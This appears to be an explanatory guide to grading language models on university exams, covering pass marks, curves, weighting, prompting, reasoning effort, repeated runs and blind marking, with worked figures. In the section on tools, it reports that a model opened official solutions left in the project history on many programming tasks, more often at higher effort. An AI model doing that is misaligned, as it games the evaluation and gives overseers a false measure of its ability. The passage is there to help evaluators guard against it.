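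There were also problems with permission. Armando Solar-Lezama, an MIT professor and co-author, said the instructors had not agreed to the use of their course material, according to a *Chronicle of Higher Education* report summarised in iSchools' *News Feature* (2023). He had believed they had agreed because another co-author, Iddo Drori, had assured him so. On 24 June, Solar-Lezama and two other MIT professors stated that Drori had posted the paper without many co-authors' consent and despite warnings about problems that needed correcting. The authors withdrew the paper.

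The professors' statement, quoted in Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023), ended with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The students' evidence did not quite establish that. 新智元 reports that the students objected to the paper's methods and left open whether a language model could pass MIT's courses.

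## What do pass marks and grade boundaries add to a score?

Claude 3 Opus's average of 59.4% at Karlsruhe corresponded to a German grade of 2.4, well above the lowest pass. The same percentage would be an F in the control engineering course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where every total below 60 gets that grade (*AE 353* syllabus, 2022). Illinois isn't necessarily stricter, because a lecturer who sets hard questions can also set a low pass mark. Researchers need to know the grading rules to interpret a percentage.

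### What to ask the examiner for

The researcher should ask for the pass mark, the grade boundaries, the distribution of the students' total marks, the average mark on each item, and the number of candidates and absences. The examiner should also say whether wrong answers lose marks, whether anyone changed the marks afterwards, and how much coursework counts towards the final grade. It is best to settle this before running the model, because a researcher who knows the model's mark may be tempted to choose the student baseline that makes the result more striking.

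Absences can change an average a great deal. Suppose 100 students register for an exam, 20 stay away, and the other 80 average 60 marks. If the university records each absence as a zero, the official average is 48. A model with 55 marks beats the official average but not the average of the students who took the exam. Universities have different rules about whom to count. The University of Missouri–Kansas City leaves students who have not finished a course out of the course's average grade and does not recalculate the average when they finish, according to its *Examinations and Grades*.

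Some multiple-choice exams deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. With four options, a common rule gives one mark for a correct answer, deducts a third of a mark for a wrong one and gives zero for a blank, so a random guess gains nothing on average. Suppose a model answers all 40 questions and gets 28 right, while a student gets 26 right and 3 wrong and leaves 11 blank. The model leads by 70% to 65% without the penalty, but the student leads by 62.5% to 60% once it is applied. If the exam paper mentioned the penalty, the prompt should too, because otherwise the model has no reason to leave anything blank.

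Examiners also change marks after an exam. They may drop a faulty item, give everyone five extra marks or offer a second attempt. Another version of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign control course let students retake each of four exams once. Marks that include a retake are not a fair baseline for a model that had one attempt. Final grades can differ even more from exam results. Those covered by Michigan State University College of Law's *Grade Curve Policy* also count attendance, class participation and midterms, none of which are in a chatbot's exam script.

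### What averages can and cannot show

A researcher who has the students' average mark on each item can see which items the model scored higher on and can recalculate the students' overall average after removing an item. This works only if the same students answered every item. If they could choose three essay questions out of five, the average for each question comes from the students who chose it, and they probably knew that topic best.

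An average doesn't show how many students the model beat. Two classes of ten students can both average 60, even if every mark in the first is between 55 and 65, while in the second five students have 40 and five have 80. A model that scores 66 beats everyone in the first class and half of the second. Researchers need the distribution of marks to estimate the model's rank, although a count of students in each five-mark band is often enough. The standard deviation is a weaker substitute. If marks follow a bell curve, a script one standard deviation above the average beats about 84% of the class, but this estimate is wrong when marks bunch near the top, as they tend to on an easy exam.

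A researcher who wants to rank the model against students on only part of an exam needs each student's marks on the individual items. Removing the diagram questions, for example, changes each student's total by a different amount, and those amounts can't be worked out from the item averages or the distribution of the original totals.

Individual marks are also the hardest data to get. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act restricts what universities may disclose. According to the University of Maryland School of Law's *Academic Standards & Honor Code*, the university limits the disclosure of personally identifiable information from education records without a student's prior written consent. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, can be the candidate's personal data. Replacing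 names with codes does not make the data anonymous to anyone who can match the codes to the names.

Removing names may not make marks anonymous in a small class, where students often know who came first. The researcher can ask for wide bands of marks, or leave out classes below a certain size. It is often simpler to send the model's marks to the examiner, who works out the rank and returns only that. If the researchers teach the courses themselves, nobody else has to share student records with them. Several of the researchers did so for a University of Minnesota study, *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023). The paper shows the students' marks as smoothed curves, with ChatGPT's mark as a line across each. One of the classes had only about 19 students.

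### Where pass marks come from

The simplest rule is a fixed standard, which the examiner announces in advance and applies whatever the results. In the Illinois course, a total of at least 90 earns some kind of A, 80 a B, 70 a C and 60 a D, and the syllabus rules out rounding and curving. Students know what total they need for each grade, and a strong classmate cannot lower anyone's grade. But if the exam turns out harder than last year's, more students fail even if they know just as much.

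Professional and medical exams often have a panel of experts set the pass mark instead. The best-known procedure is named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. The organisers recruit judges who know the subject and the candidates. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then works alone, estimating how that candidate would do on every question. For a multiple-choice question, the judge estimates the probability of a correct answer. If a judge thinks 70% of borderline candidates would answer a one-mark question correctly, it adds 0.7 to that judge's pass mark. For an open question, the judge estimates the number of marks. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark. Many panels then discuss the questions on which they disagreed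 most, look at some real results and revise their estimates.

Here is a small invented panel for an exam worth 100 marks.

| | Item 1 (20 marks) | Item 2 (30 marks) | Item 3 (50 marks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 16 | 18 | 25 | 59 |
| Judge B | 14 | 21 | 30 | 65 |
| Judge C | 15 | 15 | 26 | 56 |
| Average | 15 | 18 | 27 | 60 |

The pass mark is 60, so a script with 58 marks fails, but it would have passed if Judge C alone had set the pass mark. With so few judges, whether a script narrowly fails depends as much on who the judges are as on the script itself.

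The judges had a student in mind, which raises a further difficulty when a language model takes the exam. They expected a borderline candidate to earn most of the marks on item 1 and about half on item 3. A model could reach 60 and pass with full marks on item 3, 10 marks on item 2 and none on item 1, which covered what the judges considered the basics. This is a realistic worry because the best models on SciEx did better on hard questions than on easy ones. Researchers should therefore report the marks for each item beside the total.

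Grading on a curve bases grades on rank, so no one has to judge what a borderline candidate knows. For first-year courses, Georgetown Law's *Grading Policy* (2020) sets targets of 1% A+, 17% A, 20% A-, 39% B+ and 23% B, and allows at most 5% of the class to receive anything lower. William & Mary Law School gives an A or A+ to 10% of a class and an A- to the next 20%. A script ranked above 88% of the class would therefore get an A at Georgetown and an A- at William & Mary.

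A pass may mean very little when the grading curve is generous. Choi and colleagues tested ChatGPT in four courses where the average grade was about B+ and professors did not have to give any grade below B. ChatGPT passed all four, with a B in constitutional law (36th of 40), a B- in employee benefits (18th of 19), a C- in taxation (66th of 67) and a C- in torts (last of 75). In University of Minnesota Law School's *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*, Hickman warns against making much of the word "passing", since a C+ average would put a real student on academic probation and few students at the school ever fail.

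### How 58 marks can be a fail or a B

Suppose that 20 students take the exam for which the panel set a pass mark of 60. It is a weak cohort, with an average of 47, and these are the marks in order:

71, 64, 61, 57, 55, 54, 52, 50, 48, 47, 46, 45, 43, 42, 40, 39, 35, 32, 30, 29

The model scores 58 and fails under the fixed standard, along with 17 of the 20 students. The professor does not want to fail most of the class, so she adjusts the boundaries to give the top 10% an A, the next 30% a B, the next 40% a C and the rest a D. The minimum score is now 64 for an A, 50 for a B and 39 for a C. The model therefore gets a B, and only three students scored higher.

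Both the fail and the B are correct, because the model did not meet the panel's standard but did well compared with this class. In a class with an average of 75, the same script would probably get the lowest grade on the curve.

So far the professor has set the boundaries using only the students' scripts. Including the model's script brings the total to 21, but with the percentages rounded to whole scripts, there are still two As, six Bs and eight Cs. The model takes one of the Bs, so the student with 50 marks drops to a C, which pushes the student with 39 marks down to a D. The model's grade stays the same.

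Including several scripts from the same model distorts the curve more, because the model is then graded largely against itself. If the professor includes ten samples that each earn 58, grades are assigned as if the class had 30 students. The student with 61 marks rises to an A because the top 10% is now three scripts, and all five students with marks between 50 and 57 fall from B to C.

Other curves set a target average. If the professor adds marks until the class averages 65, everyone gains 18, and the model's 58 becomes 76. Including the model's script in the average reduces the gain to about 17.5. In a class of 200, that half-mark difference would be about ten times smaller.

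The safest procedure is to mark the model's script among the students' scripts, then remove it before setting the grade boundaries. Choi and colleagues did this at Minnesota, removing ChatGPT's scripts and recalculating the curve before finalizing the students' grades.

### The law exams at Maryland

Law professors at the University of Maryland have graded three generations of OpenAI models on the same curve as their students, so their results can show change over time. *Lawless Playground*, an article in Maryland Carey Law's magazine, lists nine grades for GPT-4-turbo from fall 2023. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* lists eight for o3 from spring 2025, and a later post on the same blog lists eight for GPT-5.5 from spring 2026.

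| Model | A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.70 |
| o3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.92 |

The averages count every exam equally and use the school's scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.33 points, an A 4.00 and a D 1.00. The post on GPT-5.5 lists "three As, two As", but the last two are presumably A-minuses with the minus signs missing. If they were As, the average would be 4.00. Among the school's 2026 graduates, a student needed an average of about 3.54 to be in the top half and 3.82 to be in the top tenth. GPT-4-turbo was far below the middle, o3 was just short of the top tenth and GPT-5.5 was in it. This comparison is rough because the students' averages cover years of courses, while the models' cover eight or nine exams.

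From GPT-4-turbo to o3, grades rose by more than three steps per exam (three steps would be from a B- to an A-). Differences between exams, classes or markers are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The professors' suggestion that progress then levelled off is much harder to support. GPT-5.5's average grade was slightly higher than o3's, and its worst grade was also higher, although it got one fewer A+.

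Their argument that GPT-5.5 may have done worse depends on excusing o3's two lowest results. In administrative law, o3 missed the overruling of *Chevron*, and in secured transactions, the professors left out an important part of the instructions. Without these two exams, o3 averages 4.00, slightly more than GPT-5.5. But a fair comparison would also look for mishaps behind GPT-5.5's lower grades. The full 0.13-point difference in the table amounts to only one grade step on each of three of the eight exams.

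The result is flat partly because o3 already had the top grade on three exams, so its successor could not get a higher grade on those. There was room to improve on the other five, but letter grades can hide progress below the top. Under a rule like William & Mary's, which permits at most one A+ in a class of 30 or more, a model could move from fourth place to second and get an A both times, so the improvement would show in its marks but not in its grade.

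The exams and the students also changed along with the model. A new exam may cover recent cases that the model was not trained on, as happened with o3 in administrative law. When exams are graded on a curve, an equally good script from the model gets a lower grade in a stronger class. The class of 2026 may also have had more practice with chatbots while studying, which would make it harder to outscore.

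Each exam probably had one marker, and another professor might have given a different grade. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the law professor Eric Posner says, "Probably for every exam, there's a distribution of reasonable grades." If markers typically disagree by one step in either direction, three such differences among sixteen grades would not be unusual.

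The marking may have changed too. After the o3 exams, the professors planned for the registrar to paste the next model's answers into the normal exam software so that they could grade them "truly blindly". This suggests that the 2025 marking was not fully blind. They also planned to give the model the syllabus or a list of cases, and to tell it to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as students do under time pressure. If they followed this plan in 2026, GPT-5.5 took the exams under different conditions from o3. The deliberate mistakes might have lowered its marks, and the extra material might have helped or hurt. When o3 received 70,000 words of notes for one course, it did slightly worse than without them.

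The professors also point to other legal tests on which progress seems to have slowed. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models in October 2026 scored 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. Scores this close could mean that progress has plateaued, or that most of the questions the models still miss are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Improvement is easier to see on a test without a top grade. In a study that Stanford University (2026) describes, 16 law professors compared anonymous answers about contract law and preferred the AI's answer to another professor's 75% of the time. These answers were for tutoring, not exams, and one result can't establish how fast models are improving, but it does show that an A+ from a class of students need not be the highest standard a model can meet.

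This evidence gives little reason to believe in a plateau. A better test would be to give o3 the 2026 exams, mix its scripts with GPT-5.5's and the students', and have the same professors mark them all. The questions, students and markers would then be the same for both models.

### How the weights produced a B at Illinois

In the control course at Illinois, ChatGPT did better than the class on the exams but finished with a lower total because of how the course weighted each part. The 2022 syllabus gives 20% to homework, 30% to two midterms, 30% to three design projects and 20% to the final exam, and University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *AE 353* (2026) has the same figures. The study took place in the fall of 2024, and its totals match these weights to the second decimal place, so the weights almost certainly applied then.

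| Part of the course | Weight | ChatGPT's mark | Class average | Points for ChatGPT | Points for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% | 18.08 | 18.29 |
| Midterms and final exam | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% | 44.86 | 42.40 |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% | 19.30 | 24.30 |
| Total | 100% | | | 82.24 | 84.99 |

The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*, gives the class average as 84.85. The averages for the separate parts add up to 84.99, but both figures are a B.

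ChatGPT gained about 2.5 points on the class in the exams and lost 5 in the projects, which required working programs and written reports. If projects had counted for 10% and exams for 70%, the same work would have put ChatGPT ahead by 87.3 to 85.8. With homework fixed at 20%, the order changes when projects make up about 17% of the course. Whether ChatGPT finishes above or below the class therefore depends partly on how much weight this lecturer gives to projects.

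Both syllabuses also allow a bonus of up to 5% for early work and a penalty of up to 50% for late work. Puthumanaillam and colleagues left early-submission bonuses for homework and projects out of ChatGPT's marks. If the class averages include these bonuses, and every student earned the full bonus on every piece, they would account for 2.5 points of the 2.75-point gap. Late penalties would have lowered the class average. A researcher should ask for the marks before either adjustment.

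The syllabuses also require students to answer the instructor's questions about work they submit, and the answers may affect the grade. ChatGPT's marks do not reflect this risk of losing marks, which is greatest for a student who copied everything without understanding any of it.

ChatGPT only narrowly earned the B reported in the headlines, since its total was 82.24 and anything below 82 is a B-. That total comes from prompts that included lecture notes and allowed follow-up attempts. When the researchers instead entered each question once, in simplified notation and without the notes, ChatGPT's marks were between 2.3 and 5.4 percentage points lower, depending on the type of work. Under the course's weights, that lowers the total to about 79, which is a C+ and still a pass.

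## How should the model take the exam?

In the Illinois control course, ChatGPT's grade rose from a C+ to a B when the researchers changed how they entered the questions. The front page of an exam paper gives students the time limit, the permitted aids and the instructions. A model has no such page, so the researcher has to set equivalent conditions before the test and publish them with the results.

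### Exam conditions for a model

The system prompt in the table is text that the model receives before the first question, often from the company that runs it. Reasoning effort controls how much working the model generates before it answers.

| Setting | What to record | Closest equivalent for students |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full version name and dates of the runs | The identity of the candidate |
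| Access | Chat product and subscription, or programming interface | None |
| System prompt and instructions | Complete text | Instructions on the exam paper |
| Reasoning effort | The company's name for the level | None; time is the nearest |
| Tools and web access | Every tool, with a log of its use | Calculator, books or internet |
| Course material | Every file supplied | Lectures attended, or notes brought along |
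| Images | Scans, separate figures or text only | The printed figures |
| Answer length | Any limit in the prompt or the software | Page limit or space on the answer sheet |
| Order of questions | Whole exam at once, in turn or separately | The whole paper on the desk |

Whether a chatbot passes can depend on which model is used. GPT-4o failed both algorithms exams at ETH Zurich, earning 46% where the pass mark was 50% and 56% where it was 60%. Ding and colleagues found that o1-preview passed both, with 62% and 92%. Someone who reported only that "ChatGPT" took these exams could therefore have reported two fails or two passes. Even "GPT-4" is inexact, because companies sometimes update their models without renaming them.

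A programming interface, or API, lets the researcher's own program send questions to the model, which makes it easier to keep the settings constant and log every answer. A chat product may add its own system prompt, remember earlier conversations or switch models without notice. But most students use chat products, so one is the better choice for testing whether a student using a chatbot would pass. In that case, the researcher should turn off its memory and start a new conversation for each exam script.

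The prompt should repeat the exam paper's instructions word for word, without extra encouragement that students don't get, such as telling the model that it is an expert. The language of the instructions may also matter. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, gave 24 models the 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam on the day it took place. With the questions in Korean, GPT-5 scored 95.7% when the instructions were also in Korean and 100% when they were in English. The difference is only two questions, so it could be chance.

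A model's tools correspond to the aids that students may bring. Writing and running programs gives a model far more help than a calculator would, so this tool is fair only if the students had computers. Web access is comparable to what students have in exams that allow the internet, though the model may also find the solutions online. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured how much access to solutions can affect results on 44 programming tasks. The model could find the official solution in the history included with the project files. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, opened that solution on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest effort they tested. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. These tasks were not exam questions, but the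 results show that a model may be more likely to look for the solutions when it is set to a higher effort.

Giving the model the lecture notes makes up for the lectures it did not attend, but in a closed-book exam it also gives the model material the students were not allowed to use. Neither supplying nor withholding the notes is quite fair, so it is best to run the exam both ways and report both marks.

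A scan of the printed exam is the closest match to what students see, but models differ in how well they read scans. On the Korean exam, Claude models did much worse with images of the questions than with typed text, while Gemini models did better with the images. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 50 undergraduate thermodynamics questions. The models of the time often did no better than chance on the ones with diagrams. But a figure isn't always necessary. Eight of the 46 Korean questions had one, and GPT-5 Codex answered all 46 correctly from the text alone. A researcher can test whether the diagrams matter by running the exam with and without them.

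### One question at a time or the whole exam

Students can see the whole exam and return to earlier questions. A researcher can come close to this by putting the entire exam into one prompt. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the questions in turn within one conversation, or start a new conversation for each. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to language models, offers all three options.

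Giving a model several questions at once, rather than one at a time, can lower its score a great deal. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts containing several problems, and put each problem once in every position so that none had the advantage of always coming first. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.7% when it received them one at a time, but averaged 52.5% when it received two to five together. On easy school mathematics, its score stayed at 96.2% with up to twelve problems in a prompt. Newer models may do better, but a researcher should test this before relying on it.

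A sensible default is to keep the parts of one question together and start a new conversation for the next question. This prevents a mistake in question 1 from affecting question 4. If later questions build on earlier answers, the model should answer them in the same conversation, because students' earlier mistakes also affect their later answers. Giving the model the whole paper in a single prompt is the most realistic way to simulate a student who uploads the paper and copies out the response.

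In *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) entered a real exam from RPTU Kaiserslautern in Germany into a single conversation. They began with a short instruction and the first of three problems, and waited for each answer before entering the next problem. They kept the exam's figures and its requests for drawings. OpenAI's o3 did better than all 90 students, 58% of whom failed.

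### Reasoning effort and time

More effort raises the score most on problems that take many steps. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol on 30 mathematics problems from AIME 2026, an American school competition, and on 198 graduate-level science questions. The model answered each mathematics problem ten times and each science question four times.

| Reasoning effort | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
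| None | 55.3% | 82.4% |
| Low | 96.7% | 91.0% |
| Medium | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| High | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Extra-high | 99.7% | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing any reasoning. A study that leaves reasoning off can therefore badly underestimate a model, but choosing between high and extra-high reasoning effort would hardly change its conclusion here. On the Korean exam, GPT-5's score rose from 82.6% to 100% as its reasoning effort increased, while asking for longer or shorter explanations made almost no difference.

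Higher reasoning effort helps little on some exams. In *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 96.5% at high effort. It had almost no room to improve, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano gained more, from 77.3% to 83.1%. But a model with plenty of room to improve may also gain little. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 diagnosed 25% of difficult medical images correctly at low effort and 26% at high effort, though high effort took six times as long. More reasoning probably does little for a model that has misread the image.

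The highest effort settings can still improve scores on long tasks. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which uses data-analysis tasks rather than exam questions, going from high to extra-high effort added 1.9 to 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models.

A model's average score can also rise with more effort while it fails some questions it solved before. When Sun and colleagues raised the effort of Inkling, another 2026 model, from low to medium, the number of science questions it solved in at least one of four attempts rose by 16, yet it failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low effort. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to combine the best answers from different settings into one exam script.

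A comparison of effort levels should use the same model throughout. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which uses questions from the international PISA tests for 15-year-olds, compared results with and without reasoning. It used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for the condition without reasoning because reasoning could not be turned off in Claude Opus 4.5. The difference between those two models' results therefore reflects the change of model as well as the change in effort.

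A given level of effort does not take a model a fixed number of minutes, so setting the effort level is not equivalent to setting a time limit. Pyeon and colleagues did set a time limit, allowing 152 minutes for all 46 questions because Korean students have 100 minutes for 30. GPT-5 Codex finished in 72 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking took 565, and its score fell from 82.6 to 12.5 when late answers did not count. The two scores seem to use different scales, since 82.6% matches 38 of 46 questions and 12.5% matches 19 of 152 points, but the drop is very large on either scale.

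Even so, this is weak evidence of how Kimi K2 Thinking would cope with time pressure. It answered the questions one after another, taking about 12 minutes on each. If the researchers had sent all 46 at once, most of the answers would probably have arrived in time. The speed also depends on the company's computers and how busy they are. A minute of a student's time has no equivalent for a model, so it is better to report the running time than to impose the students' limit.

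### When no complete answer arrives

Sometimes the connection fails and the model returns nothing. This doesn't reflect the model's ability, so it is fair to try again. Sun and colleagues and Pyeon and colleagues allowed up to five attempts. Researchers should retry only after a technical error, never because an answer was weak, and should report how many times they retried.

A model may refuse to answer a question about explosives or computer viruses, even when it comes from an ordinary chemistry or security course. The model should get zero for a refusal, as it did in the study by Sun and colleagues, because a student who left the question blank would also get zero. To support a claim about what the model knows, the researcher can add a second total that excludes the refused questions for both the model and the students.

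The hardest cases are answers that stop partway because the model has reached a limit on time or length. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) shows how much the score can depend on how these answers are counted. On a test of reasoning about space, GPT-5 scored 56.8% at medium effort. At high effort, 28 answers ran into a limit. Counting them as wrong gave a score of 52.5% (62 of 118), lower than at medium effort, while leaving them out gave 68.9% (62 of 90), much higher than at medium effort.

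Leaving out answers that were cut off by the length limit is too generous, because the model tends to run out of space on hard questions. Counting them as wrong is harsh if the researcher set the limit too low. The best solution is to use practice questions to find a limit that leaves enough room for the answer and the model's working, which may also count towards the limit. If an answer is still cut off during the test, the marker should give credit for what is there, as for a student who ran out of time.

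### Eight ways of asking at EPFL

The EPFL study shows how much the prompt and the way results are summarised can change a result when the model and the questions stay the same. Borges and colleagues excluded about 57% of the questions they collected and kept 5,579, in English and French. Of those kept, 62% were multiple choice and the rest were open. The 50 courses included between a third and two thirds of the compulsory courses in the degree programmes studied.

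GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered every question using eight prompting strategies. The researchers wanted methods that a student could copy from published research without special training. The table shows GPT-4's scores on the English questions, with margins of error of about two points.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answer the question | 51.8% | 62.4% |
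| One example | Answer after seeing a similar solved question | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Named experts | Name three experts, answer as each and combine the answers | 53.4% | 67.7% |
| Reasoning first | Reason step by step, then answer | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Reasoning with examples | The same, after seeing four worked examples | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Expert discussion | Imagine three experts who criticise one another until they agree | 63.2% | 61.8% |
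| Self-critique | Look for errors in its first answer and revise it | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Fixed stages | Restate the problem, propose an answer, assess it and confirm it | 65.0% | 63.2% |

The multiple-choice marks came from an answer key. GPT-4 itself graded the answers to the open questions as correct (1), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or incorrect (0). On a sample that teachers also graded, its average was about three points higher than theirs.

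Over the whole question bank, GPT-4 scored 55.9% when asked directly and 65.1% when told to reason first. Borges and colleagues also combined the eight answers to each question. A majority rule gave 65.8%, and taking the best of the eight gave 85.1%. Newer models usually reason without being told to, so the gain from reasoning first now depends mainly on the effort setting. Evaluators still have to decide how to combine several answers.

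Borges and colleagues used the majority results to estimate how many courses GPT-4 would pass. On multiple-choice questions, it scored at least 50% in 89% of the courses, at least 60% in 68%, and at least 70% in 38%. On open questions, it scored at least 50% in 77% of the courses. Based on the published results for individual courses, it scored at least 60% on open questions in roughly 60% of them and at least 70% in roughly 36%. GPT-4 would therefore pass most of the courses if the pass mark were 50% or 60%, but only a minority if it were 70%.

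The rates for open questions are less reliable than they look. Of the 42 courses with open questions, 15 had fewer than ten, and GPT-4 "passed" one online course based on a single answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule picks the option that GPT-4 chose most often. A student who knows nothing about the subject could do the same. Open answers differ in wording, so there is usually no most common answer, and Borges and colleagues used the most common grade instead. In their example, two answers are correct, two mostly correct and four mostly incorrect, so the question counts as mostly incorrect and earns 0.33 points. A student who handed in one of the eight answers at random would earn 0.58 on average.

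The rule can also err in the other direction. If four answers are correct and the other four are spread over the lower grades, the question earns full marks, although the student has only an even chance of handing in a correct answer. Nobody can know the most common grade until a marker has graded all eight answers. Borges and colleagues describe the majority result as what a user without subject knowledge could achieve, but this is true only for the multiple-choice questions. For open questions, the average of the eight grades would be the right estimate.

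### Why the prompt comes before the test

The table from EPFL also shows why researchers should not use the exam results to choose the prompt. The named-experts prompt was second to last on multiple-choice questions and second best on open ones. A researcher who tried all eight prompts and reported the best one for each type of question would overstate how well a student could expect the model to do, because the student has to choose a prompt before seeing the marks.

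Selecting the best prompt inflates the score even when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose an exam has 40 one-mark questions and the model has a 60% chance on each, whatever the prompt. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points from run to run. If the researcher tries eight prompts and reports the highest score, that score will average about 71%. The extra 11 points are luck, and the chosen prompt would still average 60% on a similar exam. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when the model is certain to get some questions right and others wrong.

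The remedy is to test prompts on practice questions from the same course's past papers or homework, then choose one and keep it unchanged for the exam. The practice questions should have the same format as the real ones, because the prompts performed so differently on the two types. The researcher should also use them to decide the length limit, the rule for refusals and how the software picks out the final answer. Loubet and colleagues chose their thermodynamics prompt in preliminary tests, which is sound as long as those tests did not use the exam problems.

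### The best of several attempts

The best-of-eight figure from EPFL is nearly 20 points above the majority figure, and simple probability explains why such figures are high. Let p be the chance that one sample is correct. The chance that it is wrong is 1 − p. If k samples are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

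1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time (p = 0.6) would give at least one correct answer in eight independent attempts (k = 8) with probability 1 − 0.4^8 = 0.9993.

Real samples gain much less because the questions are not equally hard for the model. On a 100-question exam, a model might always get 50 questions right, always get 30 wrong and have an even chance on each of the other 20. It would average 60% on one attempt. Over eight attempts it would solve nearly all of the 20 uncertain questions at least once but still fail the same 30, so its best-of-eight score would be about 70%, not the 99.9% expected if all questions were equally hard. A model that gets a concept wrong will mostly repeat the mistake in different words when asked again. At EPFL the eight answers came from different prompts, which probably made them more varied than eight answers to one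 prompt, yet the best-of-eight score was only 85.1%.

As in the MIT test, repeated guessing can also raise the score on multiple-choice questions. With four options, eight random guesses have a 90% chance of including the right one. In one EPFL computer science course with 229 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 66.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.0% under the majority rule. When a question counted as correct if any of the eight answers was right, GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% and GPT-4 scored 85.2%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5's answers varied more.

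### How many runs, and which result to report

The model should take the exam more than once, because the same prompt can produce a perfect answer or a nearly worthless one. When the Kaiserslautern group gave o1-preview the same thermodynamics problem three times in 2024, it earned 0.5, 4.5 and 3 points out of 4.5 (*Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems*, 2025). o3's three runs on the later exam hardly differed, but the group needed repeated runs to find that out.

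Some studies run the model once with the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each piece of text, set to zero. This reduces the variation between runs but does not reliably remove it. *AllSummedUp* (2025) cites research in which repeated runs with identical settings still gave different answers. The chat product may also use a different temperature, in which case the result does not describe what a student would get.

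More runs give a better estimate of the model's average on this exam, but even ten runs on a four-question exam are evidence about only those four questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between a model's samples from the variation between questions. Averaging more samples reduces only the first.

Marking usually limits the number of runs. Ten samples per question is a lot for people to mark, though *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) did this for university-level game theory assignments. Three runs can reveal large swings but can't establish a pass rate, because a model that passes only 40% of the time would still pass all three in 6% of such studies. To have the same 6% chance of passing ten out of ten, a model would need a true pass rate of about 75%.

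To test the claim that a student would pass with the model's answers, the researcher should have the model take the whole exam several times and report how many of the scripts pass. The researcher should also compare the average mark across all the scripts with the student average.

Taking a majority vote simulates a student who asks the model the same question several times and hands in the most frequent answer. It works for multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers. It helps when the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers, but hurts when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

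A score based on the best of several samples shows only that the model can produce a correct answer, which someone or something must then pick out. Automatic tests can sometimes do this in programming, and a proof checker can in mathematics, but picking out the best essay on contract law takes someone who knows the subject.

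## How should professors mark the answers?

Comparing a chatbot with students is fair only if markers treat its answers as they would a student's, which is hard when they know or suspect that a machine wrote them. Markers also disagree about ordinary answers. In a mock bar exam in Thailand, one examiner gave an answer 1 mark out of 10 and another gave it 8.

### How much the markers know

Blind marking means marking an answer without knowing who or what wrote it, but researchers vary widely in how much they hide from the markers. At Karlsruhe, they hid only the models' names, and the lecturers knew that a machine had written every answer.

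Mixing the model's scripts with students' scripts is better, because the same person applies the same standard to both in the same week. Waugh, Slaymaker and colleagues (2024) did this for four computer science modules at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. They gave each marker five ChatGPT scripts and ten student scripts. Every ChatGPT script from the undergraduate modules passed, according to Advance HE's *Assessment practices and student behaviours surrounding Generative AI*. Ding and colleagues note that none from the postgraduate modules did.

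Even when the scripts are mixed, markers who know that some come from a chatbot may start looking for them. Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, gave markers at two British universities a mixture of students' assignments, versions that ChatGPT had modified, and assignments that ChatGPT had written. The markers generally could not tell which was which, but suspecting AI still changed how they marked. This can also distort the student baseline, since students whose prose resembles a chatbot's may lose marks for it.

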